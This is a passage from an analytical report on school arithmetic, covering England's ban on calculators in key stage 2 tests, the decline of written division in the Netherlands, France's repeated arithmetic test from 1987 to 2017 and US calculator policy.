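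The ban was fairly narrow because only one of the three mathematics tests for eleven-year-olds had allowed a calculator, according to Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests*. A typical question on that test asked for the total cost of 23 tickets at £2.75 each. Truss expected the ban to work through teaching, saying it would "reduce the dependency on them in the classroom for the most basic sums". The former CAN schools give this some support, since they had changed their lessons when national tests arrived.

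### Objections, and the argument over Singapore

The teaching unions replied that choosing the right tool was itself a skill. Christine Blower of the National Union of Teachers told BBC News, in *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests*, that a complete ban would leave children "floundering in secondary school". But Russell Hobby, who led the head teachers' union, thought the ban need not be too disturbing as long as the test's design and marking changed too.

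When the first tests without calculators took place in May 2014, academics objected on the basis of evidence. Terezinha Nunes of Oxford expected the tests to measure calculation more and mathematical reasoning less. Ruthven called the government's arguments unconvincing. Jeremy Hodgen of King's College London, who later led the review that the Education Endowment Foundation commissioned, said that countries which banned calculators tended to do worse, and that Singapore had recently brought them back in upper primary school for that reason. *Banning calculators in primary schools a 'backward step', academics warn* (Tes, 2014), however, described Singapore's change as announced but not yet made.

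Both sides therefore cited Singapore in their support. In the mid-1990s its schools introduced calculators only at about age thirteen, so letting older primary pupils use them was a real relaxation. England's new curriculum is similar in permitting calculators near the end of primary school. Singapore is evidence against the view that a high-scoring country must keep calculators away from children altogether, but it is not evidence for or against a rule for a single test paper. A country that already teaches arithmetic very well can probably relax its rules with less risk, so its scores would be weak evidence of what the same change does elsewhere.

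The 2007 TIMSS results support Hodgen's wider claim for fourteen-year-olds but not for ten-year-olds. Full Fact found exceptions in both directions in another survey, PISA, which tests fifteen-year-olds. Hungary and Slovenia restricted calculators more than most countries and ranked 29th and 20th, while New Zealand restricted them very little and ranked 13th.

The government's other models, Hong Kong and Massachusetts, were also imperfect. Boorman notes that calculator use was rising among Hong Kong's ten-year-olds, and that the Massachusetts curriculum described calculators as able to contribute to a "rich learning environment".

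### Removing the calculator from a test

The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which writes tests for schools, had to turn one of its calculator papers into a non-calculator paper. It gave the revised paper to a large representative sample of Year 5 pupils, aged nine and ten, and compared them with pupils of equivalent ability who had taken it with calculators two years earlier. Stacey (2014), in *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn’t add up*, reports that the pupils without calculators scored slightly higher on average and did significantly worse on only two of the 30 questions.

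Stacey took this to mean that the fear of dependence was largely unfounded. If pupils had been unable to calculate without the machine, they should have lost far more than two questions when it was taken away. The coach problem suggests that removing it made so little difference because most of the difficulty lay in deciding what to calculate and making sense of the result.

But the ban and the new curriculum were both announced between the two tests, and schools may have begun to practise written methods more. In that case, the policy Stacey was criticising would partly explain why the second group did well. The average could also hide a minority of pupils who struggled without a calculator. A better design would have randomly assigned each version of the paper to half of each class. On the available evidence, most English ten-year-olds in 2014 did not depend on calculators for questions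 of this kind. This also implies that removing the calculator did little harm to their scores, so the finding is awkward for both defenders and opponents of the ban.

### Results after 2014

Before the ban, the share of eleven-year-olds reaching Level 4 in mathematics, then the expected level, was 79% in each year from 2008 to 2010, 80% in 2011 and 84% in 2012, according to the Department for Education's *Key stage 2 test results published* (2012). By 2025, 74% were reaching the expected standard.

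In 2016 the government replaced the old levels with new tests and a more demanding standard, so the ten-point difference between the two percentages does not measure a fall in performance after calculators left the tests. Results had also risen by four points from 2011 to 2012, while one of the papers still allowed calculators. A modest effect of the ban would be hard to distinguish from yearly changes of that size.

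The timing also makes the effect of the ban harder to isolate. Children who sat the 2014 tests had spent almost all of primary school under the old curriculum. The first children to start Year 1 under the new one were due to take their tests in 2020, but the government cancelled them because of the pandemic, and later children had missed months of ordinary lessons. Schools also gained a national check of multiplication tables at the age of nine, which gave them another reason to practise arithmetic. Even a steady rise in unaided calculation could therefore have come from the tables check, the new curriculum or the ban.

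Nunes's prediction about reasoning has some support. Tes reported that Maths Horizons, a group formed in 2024 to study the mathematics curriculum, found the Year 6 tests skewed towards rote arithmetic at the expense of reasoning and mental methods. The tests had been completely redesigned by then, so the calculator ban can explain only part of the skew.

### The rule in 2026

The curriculum published in 2013 told schools to introduce calculators only near the end of key stage 2 (ages seven to eleven), and only if pupils' written and mental arithmetic was secure. A new government began reviewing the whole curriculum in 2024. In the *Government Response Curriculum and Assessment Review*, published in November 2025, ministers promised to change the order in which pupils learn topics in number. They also said that the agency responsible for the tests would consider revising their mathematics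 content once the new curriculum was settled.

The draft of that curriculum, published on 30 November 2026, keeps the calculator rule almost unchanged. The Department for Education's *Mathematics*, the relevant part of the draft, still introduces calculators near the end of key stage 2, provided pupils' arithmetic is secure. Teachers should combine calculators with estimation and teach pupils "how, when and when not to use calculators". Lucas (2026), in *Primary shake-up could widen disadvantage, say experts*, reported that the changes to Year 6 tests ministers proposed in the same week concern grammar, writing and speaking.

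The draft also extends the principle to AI, which should not replace the development of secure understanding, reasoning and fluency. For calculators, the draft specifies a stage of schooling and a condition that pupils must meet first. It specifies neither for AI in that passage, so each school would have to decide when a pupil's skills are secure enough. Consultation runs until February 2027, and schools will start using the final version in autumn 2028, according to NCETM's *New national curriculum*, a guide from England's national centre for mathematics teaching.

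## The Netherlands: the decline of written division

Dutch test results, unlike England's, separate written division from the rest of arithmetic. The education ministry commissioned regular national assessments in 1986, and the testing institute Cito gave them to samples of pupils at the end of primary school, aged about twelve, in 1987, 1992, 1997 and 2004. Cito reported results by topic, so the assessments can show some skills rising while others fell.

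Janssen, Van der Schoot and Hemker (2005) reported the 2004 results in *Balans van het reken-wiskundeonderwijs aan het einde van de basisschool 4*. In *Reform under attack*, Van den Heuvel-Panhuizen summarised the changes since 1987 as percentages of correct answers and put the fall in written multiplication and division at about 1.25 standard deviations. The other figures in the last column are approximate because they are converted from percentage points at the same rate.

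| Topic | Change in correct answers, 1987–2004 | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation; number sense | about +25 points each | about +1.0 |
| Mental addition and subtraction | about +10 points | about +0.4 |
| Percentages | about +10 points | about +0.4 |
| Written addition and subtraction | about −15 points | about −0.6 |
| Written problems combining operations | about −20 points | about −0.8 |
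| Written multiplication and division | about −30 points | −1.25 |

A fall of 1.25 standard deviations means that the average pupil of 2004 would have ranked at about the 11th percentile in 1987. Test questions become less comparable as teaching changes, so Janssen and colleagues linked two overlapping comparisons, 1987 to 1997 and 1992 to 2004, instead of comparing 1987 directly with 2004. The size of the fall is therefore less certain than its direction.

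Pupils' quick recall of basic multiplication and division facts improved slightly between 1997 and 2004, and their mental multiplication and division hardly changed after 1987. They got worse at problems with larger numbers, for which they could use paper but did not have to.

An expert panel thought that 70 to 75% of pupils should reach a "sufficient" level in each topic. In written multiplication and division, about half did so in 1997 and 12% in 2004. These figures probably exaggerate the decline. If scores follow a normal curve, they imply a fall of nearly 1.2 standard deviations in seven years, almost as much as over the whole seventeen-year period, so the panels may have set different standards for "sufficient".

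### Four ways of answering a division problem

To find out what had gone wrong, Hickendorff and colleagues, a team from Leiden University and Cito, went back to the test booklets of 1,618 pupils who had answered division problems in 1997 or 2004. They sorted each answer into one of four groups according to what the pupil had written:

- long division;
- "realistic" methods, such as repeatedly subtracting multiples of the divisor or splitting up the numbers;
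- an answer with no written working;
- anything else, mostly skipped problems, along with unclear working and wrong procedures.

The methods differ in how easily a pupil can correct a mistake. Suppose a pupil working out 544 ÷ 34 has taken away ten 34s, leaving 204, and thinks that 34 goes into 204 only five times. With repeated subtraction, the pupil subtracts 170 and then the remaining 34. In long division, the pupil has already written 5 as the last digit of the answer and must notice that the remainder is too large and change the digit to 6. A pupil who writes nothing has to remember 204, 170 and the running total of 15 while working out what is left, and has no record to check after forgetting one of them.

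The table shows how often pupils used each method on the four problems that appeared in both years. It also gives the change in accuracy, which the team estimated from all nineteen problems. The last column applies that estimate to a pupil who would have had a 50% chance of answering correctly with that method in 1997.

| What the pupil wrote | 1997 | 2004 | A 50% chance in 1997 became |
|---|---|---|---|
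| Long division | 37% | 14% | 29% |
| Realistic method | 22% | 22% | 37% |
| Answer only | 26% | 45% | 29% |
| Skipped, unclear or wrong procedure | 14% | 19% | not estimated |

The reform of mathematics teaching was supposed to replace long division with repeated subtraction. Long division did decline, but pupils did not use the realistic methods more often on these four problems. Instead, more of them wrote down no working.

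Most pupils stuck to one approach throughout, so Hickendorff and colleagues also grouped them by the one they mainly used. The share who mainly used long division fell from 43% to 17%, while the share who mainly wrote nothing rose from 16% to 36%. That rise was larger among boys (from 20% to 49%) than among girls (from 13% to 26%).

### Changed methods and weaker calculation

Pupils could have done worse because they moved to a less reliable method, because they used every method less accurately, or both. To separate these causes, the team used a statistical model of the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

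log-odds = easiness of the problem + effect of the method + pupil's proficiency

The team then let the effect of each method differ between the two years. In both years, long division and the realistic methods were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than answering without written working. But every method had become less accurate by 2004. The log-odds of a correct answer fell by 0.88 for long division, 0.90 for answering without written working and 0.53 for the realistic methods.

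The team did not split the fall between the two causes, but a rough split is possible. Average success on the four shared problems fell 18 percentage points, from 61% to 43%. By 2004, 19 more answers in every 100 had no written working. How much that change lowered the average depends on how much better those pupils would have done on paper.

In an experiment reported in *Individual differences in strategy use on division problems* (Hickendorff, Van Putten and colleagues, 2010), 362 sixth-graders solved division problems under two conditions. In one they could choose whether to write, and in the other they had to. Hickendorff (2011), in *Explanatory latent variable modeling of mathematical ability in primary school*, reports that pupils who had chosen to work in their heads were 16 percentage points more likely to be right on a similar problem when they had to write. For 19 answers in every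 100, that difference amounts to a loss of about 3 points. Another 5 answers in 100 moved into the group of skipped or muddled problems, which would add a loss of at most 5 points, even if all of them would otherwise have been right.

On these figures, changes of method explain no more than about 8 of the 18 points. The other 10 or more came from pupils making more mistakes, whatever their method. Some of that may reflect changes in who used each method, since the pupils who still used long division in 2004 were a smaller and perhaps different group. The model adjusted for pupils' general mathematics level, but only relative to others tested in the same year.

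Multiplication followed the same pattern between 1997 and 2004. Pupils moved from the standard written method to splitting up the numbers or working without writing anything down, and Hickendorff found that accuracy also fell within each method. Dutch textbooks had dropped long division but still taught the standard method for multiplication as the end point of the course, so dropping long division cannot explain the whole decline.

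### The dispute over the test

The results set off a public argument in which newspapers blamed the Freudenthal Institute in Utrecht, the centre of the teaching reform. Van den Heuvel-Panhuizen, who worked there, accepted that written calculation had declined but argued that the assessment exaggerated the loss because of its questions, date and instructions.

On this view, three of the four shared problems suited mental calculation better than written calculation, especially for pupils with improved number sense. For example, a pupil can work out 872 ÷ 4 by splitting 872 into 800, 40 and 32, and 1,536 ÷ 16 by subtracting 4 from 1,600 ÷ 16 = 100. The test also contained only one large whole-number problem with a zero inside the answer, 64,800 ÷ 16 = 4,050. Pupils using long division easily lose such a zero, so more problems of this type would have favoured the newer method.

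The Leiden researchers replied that they had wanted to test whether pupils could solve division problems by any method, with paper available, rather than whether they could use a written procedure. This seems the better definition for judging skill loss. The results also fit poorly with the mental-calculation argument. If better number sense had made these problems easier to do mentally, more pupils should have got them right, but success fell from 75% to 55% on 872 ÷ 4 and from 53% to 36% on 1,536 ÷ 16.

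The objection about timing concerns the test that most Dutch pupils take in the middle of their last year of primary school, which helps determine their secondary school. Cito's mid-year results for 2004 were better than its results from May and June, and Van den Heuvel-Panhuizen suggested that schools might have started to neglect mathematics after the test more than they used to. The Leiden researchers answered that a similar slump had very probably happened in 1997, when Cito also tested pupils at the end of the year. Neither side had mid-year results for 1997 to settle the matter. The slump may have grown, but the comparison between the two years is fair unless it grew a great deal.

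The objection about instructions has the most evidence. In 2004, interviewers also tested 140 of the pupils individually. On 736 ÷ 32, 84% answered correctly, compared with 52% on the classroom test. On 7,849 ÷ 12, the figures were 60% and 29%. Nobody left the page blank in the interviews, while about a third of pupils did on the classroom test. Van den Heuvel-Panhuizen concluded that the written test had failed to show what pupils could do on paper.

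The gap is too large for written working alone to explain. If about a third of pupils gained 16 points each by writing, the average would rise by about 5 points, not 30. The interviewers could also help pupils, and a child may try harder with an adult alongside. There were no matching interviews in 1997, so nobody knows whether pupils then would have gained as much. The clearer classroom instructions in 2004 should have increased written work if they had any effect.

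Both scores are useful for a forecast. The interviews show that many pupils could still divide when prompted, so the skill had not disappeared. The classroom test shows how they performed when they had to decide for themselves whether a problem needed paper, which is closer to how people calculate outside school.

### Training pupils to write

If part of the loss was due to habit, a little practice might recover it. Fagginger Auer and colleagues tested this with the below-average sixth-graders described earlier. Before training, pupils wrote something for 59% of their answers, ranging from 33% for 31.2 ÷ 1.2 to 76% for 544 ÷ 34. When asked why they sometimes wrote nothing, about half said it did not feel necessary, 41% said it was faster, and 1% said it was cooler.

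After 45 minutes of individual practice, the share of answers without written working fell from about a third to about 15%. For an average pupil in the study, the estimated chance of solving an average problem doubled from 24% to 48%. Pupils whose written work increased more also tended to gain more in accuracy.

Training with and without a step-by-step plan probably worked equally well because the two were so similar. Pupils without the plan had to retry wrong answers, and they wrote down their working for 81% of problems in the first session and 93% in the third, although nobody had told them to.

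Another 137 classmates, all above average, took both tests without training and improved less. This makes it more likely that the training helped, although stronger pupils may have had less room to improve. There was no later test to show whether the gains lasted. The pupils had already learned written division at school, so the result is evidence about restoring a weak or neglected skill, not about teaching it from scratch.

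### Results since 2004

The decline did not continue. *Balans van het reken-wiskundeonderwijs aan het einde van de basisschool 5* (Scheltens, Hemker and Vermeulen, 2013) reported that pupils in the 2011 assessment did as well at written multiplication and division as pupils had in 2004. They did slightly better on problems combining several operations and very slightly worse at written addition and subtraction. The *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2013), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, announced that the fall had stopped. However, pupils had not regained the skill that earlier pupils had.

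By 2011 more teachers were teaching only the traditional digit-by-digit methods, and as many preferred long division as repeated subtraction. Later textbooks introduced long division in the final year, after repeated subtraction. The old procedure had partly returned without a government ban or any major change of policy.

The 2011 assessment also complicates the advice to write everything down. Among pupils working individually, those who used neither of the standard written layouts for division were the most successful, followed by those who used long division. Scheltens and colleagues found the opposite order for multiplication, with the digit-by-digit method the most successful. Pupils had again chosen their own methods, so stronger pupils may have been the ones who felt able to do without a standard layout.

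Cito's long series on separate written topics is harder to follow after that. *Rekenonderwijs in de peiling* (2021), an article from SLO, the national curriculum institute, reported that just over 80% of pupils in ordinary primary schools reached the minimum level in the 2019 assessment, and described Dutch results as fluctuating over the years. The 2019 figure covers arithmetic as a whole, so it cannot show whether written division recovered.

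### Calculators or the reform of teaching

Calculators spread during the years of steepest decline. Between 1997 and 2004, the share of classes using them rose from 80% to 97% in the final year of primary school, from 65% to 94% in the second-to-last year and from 15% to 40% in the third-to-last. Pupils with a calculator in the classroom may have seen less reason to become good at long calculations.

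But in 2004 only 2% of final-year teachers let pupils use calculators freely, and most kept them for special lessons or particular topics. Many pupils said they had not used a calculator in the part of the assessment that invited them to. Janssen and colleagues also found hardly any improvement on these problems, though one would expect some if pupils had simply moved their skill from paper to the calculator. From 2004 to 2011 the share of classes with calculators two years before the final year rose from 40% to 53%, while written multiplication and division held steady.

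The reform, called Realistic Mathematics Education, was more directly connected with written arithmetic. It began in the late 1960s as an alternative to learning procedures by rote. Before the reform, schools often spent more than fifty hours on long division, and one pupil in three still had trouble with it. A national plan of 1984 proposed making written methods less central and spending more effort on mental calculation, estimation and number sense. The planners consulted almost 300 teachers, advisers and other experts, and 95% agreed. According to Van den Heuvel-Panhuizen, the motive was to improve understanding and usefulness, not to make way for calculators. The plan did not propose abolishing long division.

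The assessments then showed almost exactly the pattern the planners had chosen. Estimation and number sense improved and written calculation declined, although the decline was larger than the planners had intended. Lesson time helps explain this pattern. Teachers reported about five hours of mathematics a week in 1992, 1997, 2004 and 2011, so any extra time for one topic had to come from another. The share of final-year teachers who regularly worked on rounding and estimating in everyday situations rose from 53% in 1992 to 82% in 2004. Less practice with long calculations would also explain why accuracy fell within every method, which a change of textbook procedure alone would not.

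The timing of the decline only partly matches the spread of reform textbooks. These books had about 15% of the market in 1987 and almost 40% in 1992. Van den Heuvel-Panhuizen puts their share in 1997 at 75%, while Hickendorff and colleagues put it above 90%, and by 2004 nearly every school used them. Pupils tested in 2004 had started primary arithmetic around 1998 and would have used reform books throughout, whereas many of those tested in 1997 had started with older ones, which fits the steeper fall after 1997. But written multiplication and division had begun to decline between 1987 and 1992, when most pupils were still learning from traditional books. Teachers may have changed their priorities before their schools changed textbooks. In a 1987 survey, only 32% of final-year teachers considered written procedures very important.

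Teachers could also resist the books, and Hickendorff found that the method they taught influenced which method pupils chose, especially in division. This is good evidence that teaching explains the disappearance of long division, but not that it explains the whole fall in correct answers, because pupils made more mistakes with the other methods too.

The change in teaching is a more convincing main cause than calculators, whose use in lessons probably had a small direct effect. Their indirect effect is much harder to estimate. Once calculators were cheap, teachers, parents and pupils may have come to think that long calculations no longer deserved so much time, even if the reformers gave other reasons.

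Schools adopted the new textbooks at different times, so records of those dates would help separate the causes. If written division fell a few years after each school changed books, whether or not its pupils used calculators, the books would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also sort the pupils' working from the 1987 and 1992 booklets, if those survive, to see whether blank pages became more common before classroom calculators did. Results from other countries would also help, including the French series in which pupils took the same arithmetic test over thirty years.

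The clearest evidence would come from a multi-year experiment that randomly assigned schools to four conditions: calculators or no calculators, each with regular or reduced practice in written calculation. Every pupil would then take the same division test without a calculator. If scores fell wherever practice was reduced, with or without calculators, lost practice would be the cause. If scores also fell in schools that kept up practice but gave pupils calculators, the calculators themselves would be causing harm. Even this experiment would not capture a gradual change in national opinion about whether the skill is worth teaching, because the researchers would have set each school's amount of practice in advance.

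## France: one arithmetic test repeated over thirty years

France's record of written arithmetic runs from 1987 to 2017, longer than the Dutch one. The same survey also covered reading and spelling, so its results help show whether arithmetic declined alone or along with other schoolwork.

### How the test works

In 1987 the education ministry tested 1,994 pupils in the last year of primary school, when most are ten or eleven. The arithmetic part had 33 questions, with six or seven calculations for each of the four operations, along with four short word problems. The ministry's statistics department (DEPP) tested new samples in 1999, 2007 and 2017.

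DEPP's *Lire, écrire, compter* (2008) reports that the 2007 test left out 11 of the original questions, including multiplications and divisions of decimals that the curriculum no longer covered. DEPP replaced them with 11 questions from the 1999 test. The 1987 and 1999 pupils had no questions in common, so comparing them depends on the 2007 pupils, who answered questions from both tests.

Linking tests through shared questions gives misleading results if a change in teaching makes particular questions harder. DEPP therefore looked for questions on which pupils of equal overall skill did better in one year than in another, and removed nine of them from the scoring. This is fairer to the later pupils but hides part of the loss. For example, if children in 1987 could divide decimals and children in 2007 had never learned to, the scores do not reflect that change.

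In 2017, DEPP used 22 questions from 1987, ten from 1999 and eight new ones, according to Le Monde's *Mathématiques : le niveau des écoliers plonge* (2019). Jean-Paul Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Lorraine, told the newspaper that including questions on reading graphs and handling data, which pupils now practise, would have given a more balanced picture. His objection is fair if the test is meant to measure mathematics as a whole, but the narrow test is more useful for forecasting unaided arithmetic.

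### The path from 1987 to 2017

The table's figures up to 2007 come from DEPP. The 2017 results come from the ministry's 2019 note, as reported by Le Monde and by Hexagone's *Évolution du niveau scolaire en France* (2024).

| | 1987 | 1999 | 2007 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 250 | 210 | 202 | 176 |
| Pupils below the 1987 median | 50% | 75% | 80% | 93% |
| Pupils above the score that the top tenth exceeded in 1987 | 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |

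Scores fell by about 3.3 points a year until 1999, by one point a year until 2007 and by 2.6 points a year after that. DEPP considered the change between 1999 and 2007 too small to distinguish clearly from sampling error.

*Niveau scolaire* (Cusset, 2025), an analysis for the government's planning office, puts the whole fall at 1.2 standard deviations. By comparison, halving the size of early primary classes raises scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Cusset's figure is based on the spread of scores among the most recent pupils, which was probably wider than in 1987. If that spread was the same as in 2007, the fall would be nearly 1.4 standard deviations on DEPP's scale, which is based on the 1987 spread.

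Stanislas Dehaene, who chaired the ministry's scientific council, told Le Monde that the best pupils were now at the level of the worst pupils thirty years earlier. This is an exaggeration, since 7% of the 2017 pupils scored above the 1987 median.

Pupils became less accurate even at simple sums. Between 1987 and 2007, the success rate fell from 94% to 83% on 19,786 + 215 + 3,291, from 92% to 81% on 1,627 − 870 and from 84% to 68% on 247 × 36. DEPP found many mistakes in addition and multiplication tables. By 2017, according to Hexagone, success had dropped from about 90% to under 80% on additions and from more than half to less than 40% on divisions. The success rate on word problems was 32%, down from more than half in 1987. Pupils also left more questions unanswered, as Dutch pupils did when they gave up written working.

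Teachers marked their own pupils' tests in 1987 and 1999, while a central team marked those of 2007 and 2017, so differences in marking could have distorted the results. But the two large falls, from 1987 to 1999 and from 2007 to 2017, were each between tests graded by the same kind of marker. If teachers marked more leniently than the central team, the change of marker would have exaggerated only the small fall from 1999 to 2007, and arithmetic may not have declined at all in those years.

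### Reading and spelling in the same survey

When the ministry repeated the 1987 reading test in 1997, pupils answered 66.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.6% in 1987 (Ministère de l'Éducation nationale, *Comparaison des performances en lecture-compréhension des élèves en fin de CM2*, 1998). Arithmetic scores fell by 0.65 standard deviations over roughly the same period. A cause that damaged all schoolwork equally, such as worse behaviour or less effort on tests, would have lowered reading scores too.

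The pattern reversed between 1997 and 2007, when reading fell by about a third of a standard deviation, mostly among weaker pupils, while arithmetic barely changed. The reading result is less certain. DEPP had to discard 16 of the 35 usable questions because their difficulty had shifted, apparently because of differences in marking, and marking moved from teachers to central markers during this period. Slides by Rocher, the statistician who wrote DEPP's 2008 report, show stable average reading levels in two other surveys.

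Spelling declined as well as arithmetic. In the same short dictation, pupils made an average of 10.7 errors in 1987 and 14.7 in 2007. Nearly all the extra errors were grammatical. For instance, the share of pupils who spelled the verb correctly in "Le soir tombait" (evening was falling) fell from 87% to 63%. Eteve, Nghiem and Chaaya (2022), in *Les performances en orthographe des élèves de CM2 toujours en baisse*, reported an average of 18.0 errors in 2015 and 19.4 in 2021. The increase from 1987 to 2021 is about one standard deviation of the 1987 scores, nearly as large as the fall in arithmetic. Nobody repeated the dictation in the 1990s, so it is unknown whether spelling began to decline at the same time as arithmetic.

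Other subjects did not show the same decline. Cusset reports that results in history and geography at the end of primary school were stable, and that reading comprehension in English rose by half a standard deviation between 2004 and 2016, when English was still fairly new in primary schools. Scores on broader mathematics tests fell less than scores on the arithmetic test. In TIMSS, the international survey, fourteen-year-olds' mathematics scores fell by 0.75 standard deviations between 1995 and 2023, while their science scores held steady.

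French schooling as a whole therefore did not collapse. The two largest losses were in written arithmetic and grammatical spelling, which both depend on practising rules until they become routine. A likely explanation is that schools gave less time to such practice. Calculators cannot have caused the spelling errors, and spell-checkers probably had little influence on ten-year-olds taking dictation by hand. But the two declines may have had different causes.

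### Possible causes

Many explanations are in circulation, and Cusset notes that researchers have rarely tested them rigorously.

A change in the social mix of pupils cannot by itself explain the drop in arithmetic scores, because scores fell in every social class. By 2017, the children of managers and professionals scored lower than the children of manual and clerical workers had in 1987.

Schools also held back fewer pupils. A third of final-year pupils had repeated a year in 1987, but only 19% had by 1997, so fewer had received extra schooling before the test. Even if repeating a year raised a pupil's score by one standard deviation, this change would have lowered the average by only 0.14 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the fall by 1999. Reading scores held steady while schools were making this change.

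In a poll that Hexagone commissioned in 2024, parents and teachers mainly blamed screens, poor discipline and failings in the school system. Smartphones and tablets cannot explain the largest fall, which was over by 1999.

The available evidence only weakly supports teaching hours as an explanation. Le Monde reported that observers blamed the recruitment and support of teachers more than primary school hours, and that France was among the countries spending the most school time on basic subjects. But the test reports do not measure how much of that time went to written calculation, and a school could keep its mathematics hours while cutting practice in long multiplication.

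The curriculum dropped some calculations with decimals, and a new version in 2002 put more stress on mental arithmetic and written procedures. DEPP suggested that this emphasis might explain why scores levelled off by 2007. The timing fits, since most of the 2007 pupils had started primary school in 2002. But scores fell again among later pupils, even though ministers called for more mental arithmetic in 2011 and 2014. Either the 2002 change had little to do with the pause, or the later instructions had less effect in classrooms.

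Rémi Brissiaud, a researcher on mathematics teaching, proposed an earlier cause. His *PISA : le redressement en mathématiques commence par les programmes du primaire* argued that the explanation must lie in something that changed between 1987 and 1999. He pointed to a 1986 change in how nursery schools taught counting, described in *Conference Brissiaud*, an account of one of his talks by the teaching union SNUipp 68. Teachers came to stress saying one number word for each object. Brissiaud thought this encouraged children to treat "three" as the name of the third object rather than as the quantity counted so far.

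The theory fits the first fall, because the pupils tested in 1987 had left nursery school before the change and those tested in 1999 started after it. It also explains why reading did not fall at the same time. It explains the second fall less well, because by 2007 the new way of counting had been in use for two decades. Other evidence does point to early teaching. Hunault (2018), in *L'enseignement des mathématiques au cycle 2*, cites a ministry study in which the share of pupils who could not write 615 in digits at the start of their third year of primary school rose from 18% in 1999 to 28% in 2013. Calculators are unlikely to have caused this rise, since writing a number in digits requires no calculation.

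The effect of calculators on scores remains an open question. In *Les acquis des élèves en calcul à l'issue de l'école primaire*, an article in a ministry journal, Chesné (2010) listed their introduction among three changes that researchers ought to examine, and asked how it had affected the lesson time spent on calculation. The other two were the "modern mathematics" reform of around 1970 and the growing emphasis on solving problems, perhaps at the expense of technique. Chesné did not claim to show that any of them lowered scores. DEPP's 2008 report contains no figures on calculator use, so researchers cannot use the series to compare pupils who often used calculators with those who did not.

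Scores also stopped falling for eight years, which would not be expected if calculators had steadily eroded written arithmetic as they became more common. An indirect effect through the curriculum, which remains possible in the Netherlands, could be uneven because curricula change at particular moments.

Teachers often name their training as the cause. Cusset finds them very dissatisfied with their initial training, which differs considerably from training abroad. A 2018 report to the government by Cédric Villani and Charles Torossian called for better training, but experts disagreed sharply about its content, according to Le Monde's *Baisse du niveau en maths* (2021). Poor training may explain why French scores are low, but it could explain why they fell only if training had become worse and this had affected arithmetic in the 1990s but not reading.

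### Do pupils catch up later?

Cusset reports that the skills of French adults are modest by international standards but are not falling, even among those aged 16 to 24. This does not fit the forecast that weaker ten-year-olds will become less skilled adults. Pupils may catch up somewhat in secondary school. In TIMSS 2023, French pupils were 41 points behind the international average in the fourth year of primary school and 28 points behind at about fourteen.

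Young people now need more years of education to reach a given level of skill, which Cusset considers a waste of resources. A general measure of adult skills could hold steady even if fewer adults could multiply 247 by 36 on paper. The adult results are therefore good evidence against a broad loss of competence but much weaker evidence about written arithmetic.

### Attempts to restore arithmetic

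In March 2018 the ministry announced a mathematics plan for the first three years of primary school, built around the number system, problem solving and mental arithmetic. Early results were not encouraging. The average score on the ministry's Cedre survey, which covers more of mathematics than the arithmetic test, was stable from 2008 to 2014 but fell by 17 points to 232 in 2019 (Pech, 2020, *Importante chute du niveau des écoliers en mathématiques*). The share of pupils below the expected level rose from 42% to 54%, according to Café pédagogique, an education news site. Pupils took the 2019 survey on computers for the first time, which may explain part of the drop. Schools with the poorest intake lost 22 points and those with the most favoured lost eight, a wider gap than the general fall in arithmetic would suggest.

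Potier-Watkins, Cauté and Dehaene (2023) found no improvement between 2020 and 2022 in how well pupils starting secondary school placed numbers on a line. All of these pupils had begun primary school before the 2018 plan, so the result is a poor test of the plan.

More recent mathematics results are better. Lefebvre (2025), in *Évaluations nationales : les maths repartent, le français inquiète*, reported a recovery in mathematics but continuing weakness in French in the national tests of autumn 2025. A report by the regional education authority, Académie de Strasbourg (2026), shows that results for pupils starting the fourth year of primary school had improved since 2023 on the comparable mathematics skills, in the region and nationally. Results for the year above were roughly stable between 2024 and 2025.

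These tests are designed to help teachers find each pupil's weak points, and Cusset warns against using such tests to compare one year's pupils with another's. The pupils tested in 2023 had been in their last year of nursery school when the pandemic closed schools, so some improvement after 2023 was likely whatever the ministry did.

New curricula, published in October 2024 and April 2025, go further than the 2018 plan. Eduscol's *Les instructions officielles pour l'enseignement du calcul mental du CP au CM2*, the ministry's guidance on mental arithmetic, requires children to memorise number facts until they can recall them almost instantly. The new curricula came too late to account for much of the 2025 improvement. Children who started primary school in September 2025 will finish in 2030, and repeating the 1987 questions then would show how much of the lost arithmetic skill pupils had regained.

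## The United States: arithmetic scores and calculator rules

Unlike the French survey, the American national test provides direct evidence about calculators, because it has given nine-year-olds the same sums with and without a calculator.

### Calculator policy since the 1970s

In a survey in the mid-1970s, 72% of respondents opposed calculators for seventh-graders, who are about twelve. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main professional body in the field, however, first endorsed calculators in 1974 and in 1980 advised schools to introduce them "at the earliest grade practicable" (Loveless, 2004, *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*). The council's 1989 standards recommended calculators from kindergarten to Grade 4 and less calculation on paper. A year later the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, wanted calculator activities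 to replace most written drills from kindergarten onwards.

The 1989 standards were voluntary, but by 2000 every state except California and Massachusetts had modelled its own on them, and publishers had revised their textbooks to match. Mathematicians and parents' groups objected, arguing that pupils learn how arithmetic works by mastering procedures such as long division. Surveys found that professors of education wanted more calculator use in schools, teachers wanted less, and most of the public wanted none for young children. The teachers' council softened its position in 2000, saying that pupils should calculate fluently with whole numbers by the end of Grade 5. By 2004 most states allowed calculators on the tests they used to hold schools to account. In 2008 the national panel found too little good research on long-term calculator use to judge its effects.

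In 2024, College Board began allowing calculators on every mathematics question of the SAT, a university admissions test. Ten years earlier, England had banned calculators from its tests for eleven-year-olds, who are about six years younger than SAT candidates. The SAT software includes a graphing calculator, and candidates may also bring their own, but since August 2025 they may not bring one that solves equations exactly or rearranges algebraic expressions.

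College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* describes the ban on algebra-solving calculators as a clarification, although the same page confirms that some previously permitted calculators are no longer acceptable. The stated reason for the ban is that these devices interfere with measuring the abilities the SAT is meant to test. Candidates may therefore use a calculator for arithmetic but must do the algebra themselves, except where they can read a solution off a graph.

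### Sums without a calculator, 1982 to 1999

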